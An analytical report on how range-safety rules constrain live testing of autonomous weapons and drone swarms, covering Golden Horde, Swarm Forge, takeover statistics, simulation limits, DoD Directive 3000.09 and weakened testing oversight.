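A glide bomb cannot hover or fly home, so it needs somewhere safe to go if coordination fails. The US Air Force tested such a fallback by accident in December 2020 under Golden Horde, a program for bombs that share data and divide targets among themselves. In *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs*, McRell (2021) reports that an F-16 dropped two of the bombs at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on December 13. The laboratory behind the technology dates the drop to December 15.

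Before the flight, a mission planner had loaded rules of engagement, and the bombs could use only an approved list of "plays", group behaviors triggered by set conditions. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the bombs made contact with each other after release and detected a GPS jammer. The rules ranked other targets above the jammer, so the bombs together chose the two most important ones. But the weapons had the wrong software load, and the new target locations never reached the navigation system, so the bombs hit a fail-safe target location instead.

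Scott called the result "only partial success" in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*. It was a better test of the fallback than a staged one because the fault was real and unexpected. However, it shows only that the fallback works when a message is missing. If the software had sent the navigation system the wrong coordinates, the bombs would presumably have flown there. The loading error also seems to have disabled both bombs in the same way, making it another shared cause of failure.

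Starting with two bombs limited the damage a loading error could do. AFRL (2021) reported that the second test, in February 2021, used four bombs, and that the last, in May, used six from two F-16s and met its three objectives. The number of pairs of bombs rose from 1 to 6 to 15. Adding vehicles in stages works best when the team fixes the faults from one test before the next, as the Air Force had time to do here.

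### Swarm Forge

Swarm Forge is a Pentagon program to test groups of small autonomous drones and get them to troops quickly. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads it and plans quarterly trials called Crucibles.

In an early demonstration, a January 2026 strike at Camp Blanding, four drones flew toward a column of inflatable tanks, with one leading the other three, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). According to Auterion, software handled navigation, spacing and the final approach, so the drones coordinated their flight, but the operator divided the work among them. A defense official did not specify whether the demonstration used AI.

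The safeguards were a small group, a human decision to strike, and unoccupied targets. Because the strikes were almost simultaneous, the operator could not watch the first hit and then call off the rest. A fault in a leader's guidance can also misdirect all its followers.

In March, the CDAO invited companies to a more demanding swarm demonstration. CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) sets a minimum of four drones and calls for control across several vendors' products and operation "in a non-deterministic manner" with poor communications. The office also wanted decentralized control, "adaptive and emergent behaviors" and little operator intervention, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026).

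Several of these features make the usual safeguards harder to apply:

- Poor communications can block a group stop command, so it needs an unjammed frequency, as flight termination does.
- Decentralized control removes the leader as a weak point, but there is then no single controller to switch off, and every drone needs its own stop receiver.
- With non-deterministic software, one safe flight is weaker evidence about the next.
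- The CDAO also wanted drones that can adjust their target categories and confidence thresholds during a mission, so the settings at the end of a flight may not be the ones the range approved.

Using drones from several vendors may reduce the chance that one software bug disables them all. However, the drones still have to share a network, and a mismatch between two vendors' messages can cause a new kind of failure.

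The office chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for the June Crucible (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*), though RTVI, summarizing Bloomberg, counted 27. Lockheed Martin says it demonstrated offensive and defensive swarm software there. The best evidence about safety would be how many drones flew together, how close they came to each other and how often anyone stopped them, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published those figures.

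Groups of armed drones also leave more duds. If 20 armed drones attack and 1 warhead in 20 fails to explode, one dud will remain on average for a technician to approach. The Drone Dominance Program, a separate Pentagon effort to buy attack drones, requires warheads with a visible sign of whether they are armed, a timer for safe separation, arming on command, and logic that ends the mission or makes the warhead harmless. A single command that arms the whole group would be another way for one error to affect every drone, so a cautious team would arm them one at a time.

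### Can a safe test still test a swarm?

Safe spacing and small numbers may remove the group behavior that a team wants to study. If each drone reacts to neighbors within 100 meters but the range requires 140 meters between drones, no drone ever reacts to another, so the test is safe but produces no swarm behavior. Traffic jams and chains of evasive turns also occur only when many drones fly close together.

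Auterion had shown its swarm software with at least 20 drones, and its chief executive said it scales well beyond current tests (Rozouvan, 2026, *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*). Going from 20 drones to 200 raises the number of drone pairs from 190 to 19,900. The software may well carry that many messages, but that would not show how 200 drones behave around each other.

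One way to reduce the risk of collisions is to mix live vehicles with simulated ones. AFRL planned live and virtual testing for Golden Horde. With 4 real drones and 46 simulated ones, the software on each real drone can respond to a group of 50, but only the 6 pairs of real drones, out of 1,225 pairs in total, can physically collide. This tests the software's decisions well, but it leaves out the air that real drones stir up, a radio channel with 50 real transmitters on it, and most shared faults like the one in Sydney.

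Another option is to drop the spacing limit and let drones collide. If they carry chalk instead of explosive, as in the Maryland demonstration, and fly over cleared ground, a collision destroys drones but hurts nobody. The spacing limit then only saves the cost of replacing drones, so a team with cheap drones can relax it while keeping the boundary and the stop command, which protect people.

In a dense swarm with live warheads, one explosion could destroy neighboring drones or set off their warheads, scattering debris and duds. A team can instead fly a dense swarm carrying chalk in place of explosives and a widely spaced swarm carrying live warheads, but it would then have to infer how a dense, armed swarm behaves from tests that each lack one of those conditions.

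## How safeguards decide what gets tested

Safety rules can shape a test program, as when a team flies its swarm close together with chalk but widely spaced with live warheads. The test envelope is the full set of conditions in which a range allows a team to test a system. Each planned condition, such as one speed at one height, is a test point. The envelope usually covers less than the vehicle can do. An F-16 can fly a few hundred feet above the ground, but the Guardrails tests on the X-62A had a floor of 18,700 feet.

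### From proposal to decision

Suppose the team with the diving drone, used earlier to explain run-time monitors, wants learned software to dive at 150 meters per second, 30 degrees below horizontal, and pull up at 5 g. On a range that follows the Range Commanders Council's standard 323-18, the proposal would go through roughly these steps (the numbers are invented):

1. Hazard analysis: the team lists and rates the hazards, such as a late pull-up or a broken wing. If the drone broke up 2,000 meters above the ground, wreckage could land 1.8 kilometers ahead, ignoring air resistance, so at least that much ground has to be empty. The team has to redo the ratings if the test moves to another range.
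2. Limits: the team sets a floor 1,000 meters above the ground, a top speed of 160 meters per second and a maximum load of 5.5 g.
3. Stop conditions: a safety monitor calls off the dive if it gets steeper than 35 degrees, if the drone's data stop arriving for 2 seconds, or if the chase pilot loses sight of it.
4. Safety review: an official with the authority to accept the remaining risk examines the analysis. The Council leaves the procedure to each range.
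5. Decision: the official approves the dive if it meets the criteria. Otherwise the team can change it, the range commander can sign a waiver, or the range can refuse.
6. Follow-up: the team checks whether the controls worked and adjusts them before continuing.

The Council requires ranges to keep records of risk assessments and waivers, but it has no such rule for test points that a team changes or drops before the review, so tests that were never run are less well documented than risks that were taken.

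### Build-up

In build-up, a team starts with easier test points and moves to a harder one only after the measurements agree with the prediction, so it would not fly the 30-degree dive first. The table shows what would happen if the drone could pull only 3.4 g, perhaps because of a heavy rocket that nobody had allowed for.

| Dive angle | Predicted height loss | Actual height loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
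| 10 degrees | 35 m | 41 m | 6 m |
| 20 degrees | 86 m | 109 m | 23 m |
| 30 degrees | 152 m | 203 m | 51 m |

The team might mistake the 6 meters for measurement error, but at 20 degrees the difference is over a quarter of the prediction. The team stops, finds the weak pull-up and corrects its prediction for 30 degrees. This works because the same physics governs all three dives. The X-62A team also used build-up, flying defensive maneuvers before nose-to-nose passes.

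The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also recommends gradually widening the scope of tests. A team starts with one component, such as a target detector and its camera, then moves on to groups of components, the whole vehicle and finally several vehicles. At each stage, it first runs large numbers of cheap simulations. It drops the conditions that the software clearly passes or fails, and runs the more expensive live tests only on the rest. If a live result contradicts the simulation, the team looks for the flaw in the simulation, fixes it and runs the tests again.

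Testers start small because they cannot test everything. The Department estimates that weather, terrain, clutter and threats can combine into billions or trillions of conditions. The X-62A crew in the missile-evasion tests flew about 17 test points per flight, and at that rate a billion conditions would take about 59 million flights. Simulation is the only practical way to sort through them, but if a simulation wrongly rates a condition as easy, that condition may never be tested on the range.

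### Does build-up work for learned software?

Moving from easy test points to harder ones works less well for a learned component, because it may have no underlying physics that lets engineers predict its output from one condition to the next. The Department gives the example of a vision component that is supposed to recognize stop signs but reacts to a certain shade of red. Such a detector could pass in bright sun and at dusk, then fail at noon next to a red barn. A test point that looks easy to an engineer may not be easy for the software, so passing it is weak evidence that the system will pass the next one.

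Updates also limit how much reliability live tests can show. If a team flies 20 test points between updates and passes all of them, it has shown with 95% confidence that the version is at least about 86% reliable. If every update resets the count, live tests will never show more than that, however long the program lasts. A full reset is probably too strict, since most small changes leave most behavior alone, but with a neural network nobody can tell beforehand which behavior has changed. The practical compromise is to repeat a fixed set of old test points after each update.

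To reduce this work, the Department mainly suggests code isolation, which keeps safety-critical software such as the flight controls separate from everything else, so that changes to noncritical software need only limited testing. Isolation keeps the existing evidence about the flight controls and the run-time monitor valid, but it does not reduce testing of the learned controller, which is the part that changed.

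Software that keeps learning after deployment is harder still to test, because a test result describes the software only as it was at the time. The guidebook describes a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may also lead it to avoid brown terrain it could cross.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing and, unlike the guidebook, is binding. It states that training the same software twice on the same data can produce different models. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for it mature. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train dogfighting software, so the manual does not cover some of the most ambitious flight tests.

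The manual requires independent test data that developers never see. Range teams could apply the same idea to live test points. If engineers retrain the software after every failure, passing the same point later may only show that the software has learned that point.

Build-up is still useful if the team orders its test points by the harm a failure would do instead of by how difficult they look. Evidence about the run-time monitor's recoveries still applies after the software is retrained, so the team can keep lowering the diving drone's altitude floor even if it has to collect new evidence about the software's own behavior. A good monitor can widen the test envelope in this way, and the Department of Defense lists more aggressive exploratory testing among the benefits of run-time assurance.

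According to the guidebook, "fly-fix-fly" development, in which engineers fix safety failures only after they happen, makes safety harder to achieve. General Gaydon, however, has offered companies room to "fly, fail, fix, fly" on Army ranges. The two positions are compatible only if the failures happen where a crash would harm nothing but the drone.

### The rules that remove tests

Two rules in the Range Commanders Council's 323-18 can remove a test from the program. The first covers hazards that nobody has identified yet and lists "adjustment or elimination of test events" as one option. A team does not have to drop a test under this rule if the responsible official accepts the risk.

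The rule on hazardous test points is stricter. A range that relies on a qualitative judgment of the danger to people must avoid a hazardous test point unless there is a "compelling requirement" for it, a phrase the Council does not define. The Council also lists a compelling need for data as a possible reason to use a qualitative judgment. Read literally, this would let a range judge a test qualitatively even when it could have calculated the risk, though the introduction to the same chapter describes a narrower case.

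Test data is needed most when nobody understands how the vehicle behaves, which is also when judgment without numbers is weakest. The program that wants the test is usually also the one best placed to explain why it is necessary. A commander could reasonably ask what decision depends on the data and whether a safer test would provide enough of it.

Neither rule stops a team from risking its own vehicle over empty ground, but a gentle flight may be refused if it needs people underneath. The safeguards therefore block tests mainly based on who is nearby, and only partly based on how likely the vehicle is to fail.

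### Keeping part of a dangerous condition

A team that can't fly a dangerous condition can often fly an altered version of it:

| Dangerous condition | Safer version | What the software misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a truck with a driver | An empty, simulated or remotely driven truck | A driver who swerves or gets out |
| Two drones flying close together | Greater separation, or one simulated drone | The other drone's wake and its real position errors |
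| A fast head-on encounter | The same encounter at half the speed | The longer turn needed at full speed |
| Jammed radio and navigation | Simulated jamming | The irregular effects of real interference |

Slowing a drone down increases the time available and also lets it turn more quickly. At a 30-degree bank, a drone flying at 30 meters per second needs 8.3 seconds to turn through 90 degrees, but at 15 meters per second it needs 4.2. Software that starts its turn just in time at the lower speed would start too late at the higher one, unless it also allowed for the wider turn.

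Several of the safer versions use live-virtual-constructive testing, which mixes real and simulated participants, as in the swarm example. Live participants are real vehicles and people in a real place. Virtual ones are simulators, often with a person at the controls, and constructive ones exist only in software. The Department of Defense advises teams to begin with mostly constructive elements and add virtual and live ones as the system matures. In its 2024 manual, the department also says the method should support live testing and repeat particular scenarios exactly, which is hard with real trucks and weather.

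In the Edwards trials, the two Lynx drones searched for a constructive vehicle, one that existed only in simulation. Lutz and colleagues had the simulation move it around a racetrack pattern, and the drones' software received data about it as if it were there. This meant nobody had to drive under two experimental aircraft. The drones were real, so the range's separation limit ended the task.

That suited the Edwards team, which was testing the Watchdog, but a team studying cooperative tracking would have lost the test just as the cooperation began. Such a team could have gone further by simulating the second drone too, since a real drone can fly right up to a simulated one. The simulation would then have to reproduce the second drone's position errors and radio delays, which may cause the trouble in a real pair.

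Lutz and colleagues also planned to simulate jamming of the drones' communications and satellite navigation. The software would behave as if it had lost the signals, while the range kept its real link to the aircraft. Real emitters, like those at Camp Grayling, test the equipment better.

### An illustration: breaking off an attack

The munition in the following example is imaginary, and the range's answers are inferences from standards 323-18 and 321-23, not decisions by a real range.

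A loitering munition dives at a parked truck at 50 meters per second, 30 degrees below horizontal. Its software should abort the dive if people enter the target area. Its camera can recognize a person from 200 meters away, and the munition takes 1 second to react before pulling up at 3 g, about 1 g of which offsets gravity.

height lost while reacting = 50 × sin 30° × 1 = 25 m

radius of the pull-up = 50² ÷ (2 × 9.81) = 127 m

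height lost during the pull-up = 127 × (1 − cos 30°) = 17 m

The munition has to start reacting at least 42 meters above the ground, when it is 84 meters from the truck along its dive path. It covers the distance from 200 to 84 meters in 2.3 seconds, and recognizing a person can prevent the strike only during that time. The team proposes five tests.

| Proposed test | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
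| An inert munition dives at an empty truck, and a heated dummy on a remote-controlled sled moves into view | Permit | The range can clear the ground, and a failure destroys only a dummy |
| The same test, with the dummy appearing later on each dive | Permit | A failure is no more dangerous, and the team finds the point at which the software reacts too late |
| The same test with a live warhead | Replace with an inert munition | The explosive has no bearing on whether the software breaks off |
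| Soldiers walk into the target area during an attack | Replace with dummies, or with recorded images of soldiers fed to the software | The software can respond to people without anyone being under the munition |
| Volunteers walk into the area during a real dive by an inert munition | Refuse | The volunteers' safety would depend on the software under test |

If the software successfully breaks off the attack, a munition with a live warhead is still flying, possibly armed, and needs a safe place to come down. An inert munition can land by parachute or crash in a cleared field.

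The range would refuse the volunteers even though the munition is inert, because it would hit as hard as the same weight dropped from 127 meters. If earlier tests suggested that the software fails to break off in 1 dive out of 100, a volunteer standing at the aim point would have about a 1% chance of being hit per dive. That is 1,000 times the limit in 321-23 for a person essential to the mission, which is 10 in a million. To meet the limit, the software could fail at most once in 100,000 dives, and showing that would take about 300,000 successes in a row, as in the swarm calculation. The range would therefore need to know the failure rate, which the test is meant to measure, before it could allow the test.

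A compelling requirement for volunteers would be hard to argue while dummies can answer most of the question. An independent cutoff that aborted every dive would lower the risk to volunteers, but it could also fail, and it would spoil the measurement. If it acted 134 meters from the truck, one second before the last possible moment, testers would have only 1.3 seconds to observe what the software does by itself.

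Dummies do not run, crouch behind the truck or carry a wounded friend, so the team may still want data on real people. It could mount the munition's camera and computer on a crewed helicopter, without connecting them to the controls, and record when the software would have aborted the attack. If the pilot followed the munition's dive but leveled off 100 meters above the volunteers, the helicopter would stop descending just as the camera came close enough for the software to recognize anyone. A zoom lens would have to simulate the last 2.3 seconds of the dive.

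## What safety-constrained tests cannot show

In the example of the loitering munition, keeping volunteers away from the dive protects them, but it also leaves the team without a direct measurement of what the software does around real people. Other safeguards have similar costs, and together they limit what a safe test record can say about a weapon in use. The argument runs as follows:

1. The failures that matter most in use are attacking the wrong target, carrying on after a lost link, and interacting with other systems in ways nobody planned.
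2. A range permits a test only if it can contain the harm or show that harm is improbable.
3. Teams therefore leave these failures out of live tests, simulate them, or let a safeguard interrupt them.
4. An interrupted run does not show how it would have ended.
5. A test record without harm is therefore weak evidence about the same weapon without the range's safeguards.

The Pentagon worries about much the same failures. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to reduce unintended engagements, in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to attack. Its listed causes include degraded communications, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Testers can jam a radio and set out decoys on a range, but they cannot plan a test of a situation they have not anticipated.

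Ranges limit harm to people and valuable property, but they mostly leave a team free to crash its own drone over empty ground. Live tests therefore exclude only some of the worst failures.

| Failure | What a range can let happen | What it can rarely let happen |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the wrong target | An inert munition hits the wrong empty truck | The software meets a driver, a crowd or a wounded soldier |
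| Carrying on after a lost link | The drone keeps searching over cleared ground | It searches for as long and as far as it could in a war |
| Unplanned interaction | Cheap drones carrying chalk collide | Many live weapons meet an enemy's autonomous weapons |

When a range ends flights soon after the link is lost, its tests cannot show errors that build up later. Suppose a munition can search for 30 minutes without contact, but the range ends every flight 60 seconds after the link drops. Sixty runs give the team an hour of observation, all from the first minute after link loss. If the munition's position estimate drifts by half a meter per second when satellite navigation is jammed, the error is 30 meters when the range ends the flight. Over a full 30-minute search in a war, it could reach 900 meters, enough to put the munition outside its attack area.

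A range with enough cleared ground could avoid this by jamming only the mission link, keeping a separate termination link, and letting the munition continue searching. The argument is therefore strongest for small ranges and for failures that involve people.

Lutz and colleagues, who developed the Watchdog range safety monitor flown at Edwards, acknowledged that traditional test methods were not designed to reveal everything that can emerge when an autonomous system interacts with a complex world.

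### Counting interrupted runs

A takeover here means that a safety pilot, a monitor or the range safety officer takes control from the software or ends the flight. Suppose a team flies 100 runs and has takeovers in 8, and nobody is hurt. Some of the takeovers may have prevented an accident, and others may have interrupted a harmless turn.

harmful share without takeovers = takeovers that prevented harm ÷ 100

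This share can be anywhere from 0 to 8%, and the safe record is consistent with every value in that range. To allow for chance, the table also gives the highest underlying rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

| Takeovers that prevented harm | Harmful share of these 100 runs without takeovers | Upper bound on the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 4% | 8.9% |
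| 8 | 8% | 14.0% |

A team can narrow the range by investigating the takeovers. If the recordings show that 5 were needless, 1 prevented a crash and 2 remain unclear, between 1% and 3% of the runs would have caused harm without a takeover. A program that reports no harm in 100 runs without publishing such findings leaves readers with the full range. If it also omits the number of takeovers, readers can't set an upper limit. They can't set one for the X-62A dogfights either, because the safety trips were uncounted.

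Leaving out the interrupted runs makes the estimate worse. The team could report 92 completed runs without harm and calculate an upper bound of 3.2%, but the 8 excluded runs are the ones in which something looked wrong. Statisticians call this informative censoring. Ignoring patients who quit a drug trial because the drug made them ill would be the same mistake.

### Sixty clean runs

Even if nobody has to take over in any of 60 runs and none causes harm, the zero-failure formula used for flight termination systems puts the upper bound on the harmful rate at about 4.9%. At that rate, an army that launched 1,000 of these munitions could expect about 49 harmful outcomes.

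The bound also covers only the conditions that the team tested. Suppose that 90% of launches in a war would resemble the tests and 10% would involve something the range did not permit, such as people walking near the target. The tests give no limit on the failure rate in that last 10%, so in the worst case every one of those launches goes wrong:

0.9 × 4.9% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 14.4%

Ten times as many clean runs would lower the 4.9% to 0.5%, but the total would fall only to about 10.4%. After the first few dozen runs, the team gains more from finding a safe way to test part of the missing 10% than from repeating what already works. The real rate is probably far below the worst case, since nobody expects the software to fail every time people are nearby, but that expectation comes from engineering judgment rather than live tests.

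Sixty runs also count as sixty only if they are independent. Sixty runs with the same truck in the same field on the same afternoon give much less information than sixty runs in different scenes.

A munition that breaks off every attack will never hit the wrong target, so even a useless weapon can have a clean safety record. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 accounts for this by defining minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. Testers therefore have to report how often the weapon attacked when it should have, as well as how often it did harm.

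### Takeovers as evidence

Testers can reasonably reply that a takeover is useful data. Engineers learn more about where the software goes wrong from eight well-recorded takeovers than from 92 uneventful runs. The Department of Defense's 2024 test manual requires test teams to document unexpected or emergent behavior, meaning unprogrammed behavior that arises when parts of a system interact.

When a backup controller takes over from the software under test, the test shows only how the failure begins. Testers often leave the software running after the takeover and record the commands it would have given. These recordings are useful only for the first second or two, because after that the vehicle is no longer where the software would have taken it. If the backup controller turns away a drone flying at 30 meters per second, the drone could be well over 100 meters from the software's path within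 5 seconds, and its camera would record a different scene.

A better remedy is to let more runs finish. Suppose 6 of the 8 takeovers protected only the drone, because the ground below was empty. If the team had accepted the risk of a crash in those 6 runs, only 2 of the 8 runs would have remained unresolved. For cheap drones, this may be the best use of a large range.

A safety pilot's success in taking over also doesn't show that a soldier could do the same in a war. The safety pilot expects trouble and has trained for it, while the soldier would be tired and have several other things to watch, if anyone were supervising at all. The Department of Defense requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior, so a team needs some runs in which an ordinary operator supervises the weapon and the safety pilot intervenes only at the last moment.

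### Inert weapons and the decision to attack

Another reply is that the software can't detect whether a munition is inert or live, so a test with an inert one covers the whole decision to attack. The missing explosive would then hardly matter if the concern is bad decisions.

The 4.9% bound covers attacks on the wrong vehicle only if the field contains other vehicles that the software could attack by mistake. Sixty runs with a lone tank don't test for that error. Adding five parked vehicles that the software should leave alone would give it 300 chances to make the error over the same 60 runs. Those chances would not be independent, since the vehicles appear in the same images, but the test would at least measure whether the software attacks the wrong vehicle.

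Tests with inert munitions also don't show the weapon's effect. The Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage, even if the weapon hits the right object. Suppose an inert munition hits the correct truck, parked 30 meters from an occupied house. Observers would score a success, but the same hit with a live warhead whose fragments are dangerous to 200 meters could be an unintended engagement. A team can correct for this by drawing the warhead's danger area around each inert hit and counting everything inside it.

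Tests with inert munitions can show much about whether the software picks wrong targets, provided the team fills the scene with things the software could misidentify. They don't show how the software behaves around people who run or hide.

### Simulation

The Pentagon relies mostly on simulation to test systems in dangerous conditions. Its manual requires every test strategy to include modeling and simulation that supports the testing of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Testers also have to connect the live system to simulated environments so that they can explore failure states safely, and focus on checking that the simulation faithfully represents the system and its surroundings.

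A team can check a simulation's fidelity only where it has real results to compare it with. It can fly the munition at a dummy, simulate the same flight and compare the two. The range would never permit a live test against a frightened crowd, so the team has to rely on simulation there without being able to check it this way.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. In 100,000 simulated attacks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003%. Suppose the team thinks there is a 5% chance that its simulated people are wrong in a way that matters, and that the software would then fail 10% of the time in reality. The expected failure rate is at least

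0.05 × 10% = 0.5%,

over 150 times the bound from the simulation. Another million simulated attacks would not change it, because the remaining doubt is about the simulator.

Simulation is much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If the software attacks a simulated person who crouches, the team can put a crouching dummy on the range the next day and find out whether the failure is real. The team can't check a long run of simulated successes this way. Teams can still get partial evidence about people from recorded images and from cameras on crewed aircraft, so the gap in evidence is smaller than the argument suggests, but more simulation can't close it.

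### Fielding the monitor with the weapon

Keeping the run-time assurance monitor on the weapon in service changes the estimate more than any other reply, because the system tested on the range is then the one used in war. The 8 takeovers count as part of how the weapon works, so the team has 100 real runs without harm, and the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3.0% instead of a possible 14.0%.

Lutz and colleagues considered safety on the range a more immediate problem than safety in military operations, but expected solutions to one to help with the other. The Department of Defense wants testers to support monitoring of fielded systems, including automatic alerts, disengagement, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The F-16's ground collision system shows that pilots will accept a monitor in service if it rarely interferes.

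This works for limits that stay the same in a war, such as a minimum height, a maximum search time or an attack area. But much of a range's protection, including cleared ground, patrols, the range's own radar and a transmitter on an unjammed frequency, does not go to war with the weapon. If an officer watching a radar screen made one of the 8 takeovers, that takeover would not have happened in the war.

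An enemy can also exploit a monitor. If the monitor ends the flight when satellite navigation fails, a jammer becomes a cheap defense, and commanders would have a reason to loosen the monitor. Even without jamming, an army would waste 40 of every 1,000 munitions if half of the 8 takeovers were needless. Directive 3000.09 requires changes made after initial operational testing to be tested to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. That requirement would presumably cover loosening the monitor, but only if somebody treats a new setting as a change.

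Human supervision can change in the same way. Current US practice has a person initiate each action, but revised targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes a future in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If such systems are fielded, tests in which an operator approved every shot will provide much less evidence about how the same weapon behaves when the operator only watches.

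### Crewed aircraft and older weapons

Air forces qualify and accept fighters without firing live missiles at crewed jets, so defenders of constrained testing can fairly ask why autonomous weapons should meet a higher standard.

The same safety limits on testing matter more when software chooses the targets, partly because range tests never examined that choice very well. Engineers can predict an aircraft's response to a 30-degree dive from physics and its response at 20 degrees. In a crewed aircraft, the choice of target comes from a pilot, whom the air force has trained and assessed for years, and who can usually tell an ambulance from an armored vehicle without having practiced on that particular ambulance.

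Tests can miss rare errors that appear in war, even in older automated weapons. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, although Patriot had been in service for many years and people supervised it. A war exposes a weapon to friendly aircraft far more often than a test program can. If the batteries had observed friendly aircraft a million times and misjudged 1 in 500,000, they would have shot down two on average. A test program with 6,000 such observations would have had only about a 1% chance of revealing the error.

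Missiles are in service even though safety also constrains their tests, so constrained tests alone don't rule out fielding a weapon. Armed forces manage the remaining uncertainty by restricting how they first use a weapon, watching it closely and changing it when it fails. The limits of testing are a reason to do the same for autonomous weapons, with tighter restrictions at first, but they don't show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

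### What US policy requires on realism

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic developmental and operational testing of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whichever purchasing route the program uses. The testing must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior and show that the weapon works in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". After initial operational testing, the Pentagon's testing office can require tests of any new operating state (a mode in which the system can run), and a change in how the system moves between states can mean testing the whole weapon again.

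The directive does not require ranges to accept more danger for the sake of realism. Both sets of rules apply, and the Department of Defense asks testers to plan for range safety and to simulate what they can't test live. The manual does not appear to include a method for scoring a run that a safeguard interrupted. A simple rule would help, such as reporting every takeover and treating each unexplained one as a possible failure.

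The directive also sets no numerical standard. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the department leaves it to its research office to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. In the 2012 edition, the measures were to "ensure" the result. Paul Scharre, in a 2023 analysis for CNAS, a Washington think tank, called the change a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, because no finite number of tests can guarantee that a rare failure won't happen. But the department still needs a number for "sufficient", or at least someone willing to say when the evidence falls short.

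For many autonomous weapons, that person is a senior official. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it enters service, when they verify that it was tested under realistic conditions. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that attack only equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend staffed bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The separate requirement for realistic testing still applies, but the officials best placed to notice inadequate testing no longer review the weapon.

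The directive's current text may be replaced. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Ruben Gallego objected that the 90-day deadline left too little time to analyze the risks to US troops, and asked the Pentagon to explain by June 26 how the new edition would prevent friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new edition appears to be public. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. The definitions affect which weapons need senior approval more than which need testing, because the testing rules already cover semi-autonomous weapons.

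A Senate committee has approved its own rules on autonomous weapons. At the end of November, leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees were still negotiating the annual defense bill, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, so the rules were not yet law.

### The testing office since 2025

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs the independent Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The office approves operational and live-fire test plans for the programs it oversees. DOT&E is the natural place to raise the problem of interrupted runs because it judges whether a test was realistic enough to prove anything, rather than whether it is safe, which is the range safety officer's job.

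In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within a week. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that the office had 94 employees at the time. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list because they had finished testing or ended, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop.

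Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That is plausible for range safety, since the ranges enforce their own rules, but a clean test record still needs a second opinion. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the remaining staff had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know. The staff told GAO that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify a weapon in which this had happened.

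Fast-track programs get the least scrutiny. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programs in the "middle tier", a purchasing route meant to field new equipment quickly, and its staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid required tests (Military Times). The directive's testing rules still apply to autonomous weapons in these programs, but the only one checking the tests may be the service that wants the weapon. Pressure to move fast is also growing. Hegseth's memo of September 30, 2026, assigned the Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems to design a purchasing process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

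Outsiders also have less access to test results. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) reports that by August 2026 DOT&E had put its annual reports, including ones that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable for new reports, but it is a poor reason to remove old ones, which any interested government could already have copied. Without the reports, readers have no independent account to compare with a company's claim of a clean test series.

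### Trials in combat

A combat trial avoids the range's restrictions but loses most of its measurements. In 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single trial in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode that attacked any target in a set area. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency retelling reports by Ars Technica and New Scientist, piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the company concluded that its drones had killed them. Nobody appears to have watched the attacks, and artillery or another drone could have killed the soldiers. The account does not give the number of drones launched, what else they hit, or who else was in the area, and the company has a commercial interest in the claim. A Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems,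 with people making the key decisions. Even if the claim is true, the mode did not have to tell soldiers from civilians, so the trial provides no evidence about how often a system would confuse them, which is the error hardest to measure in range tests.
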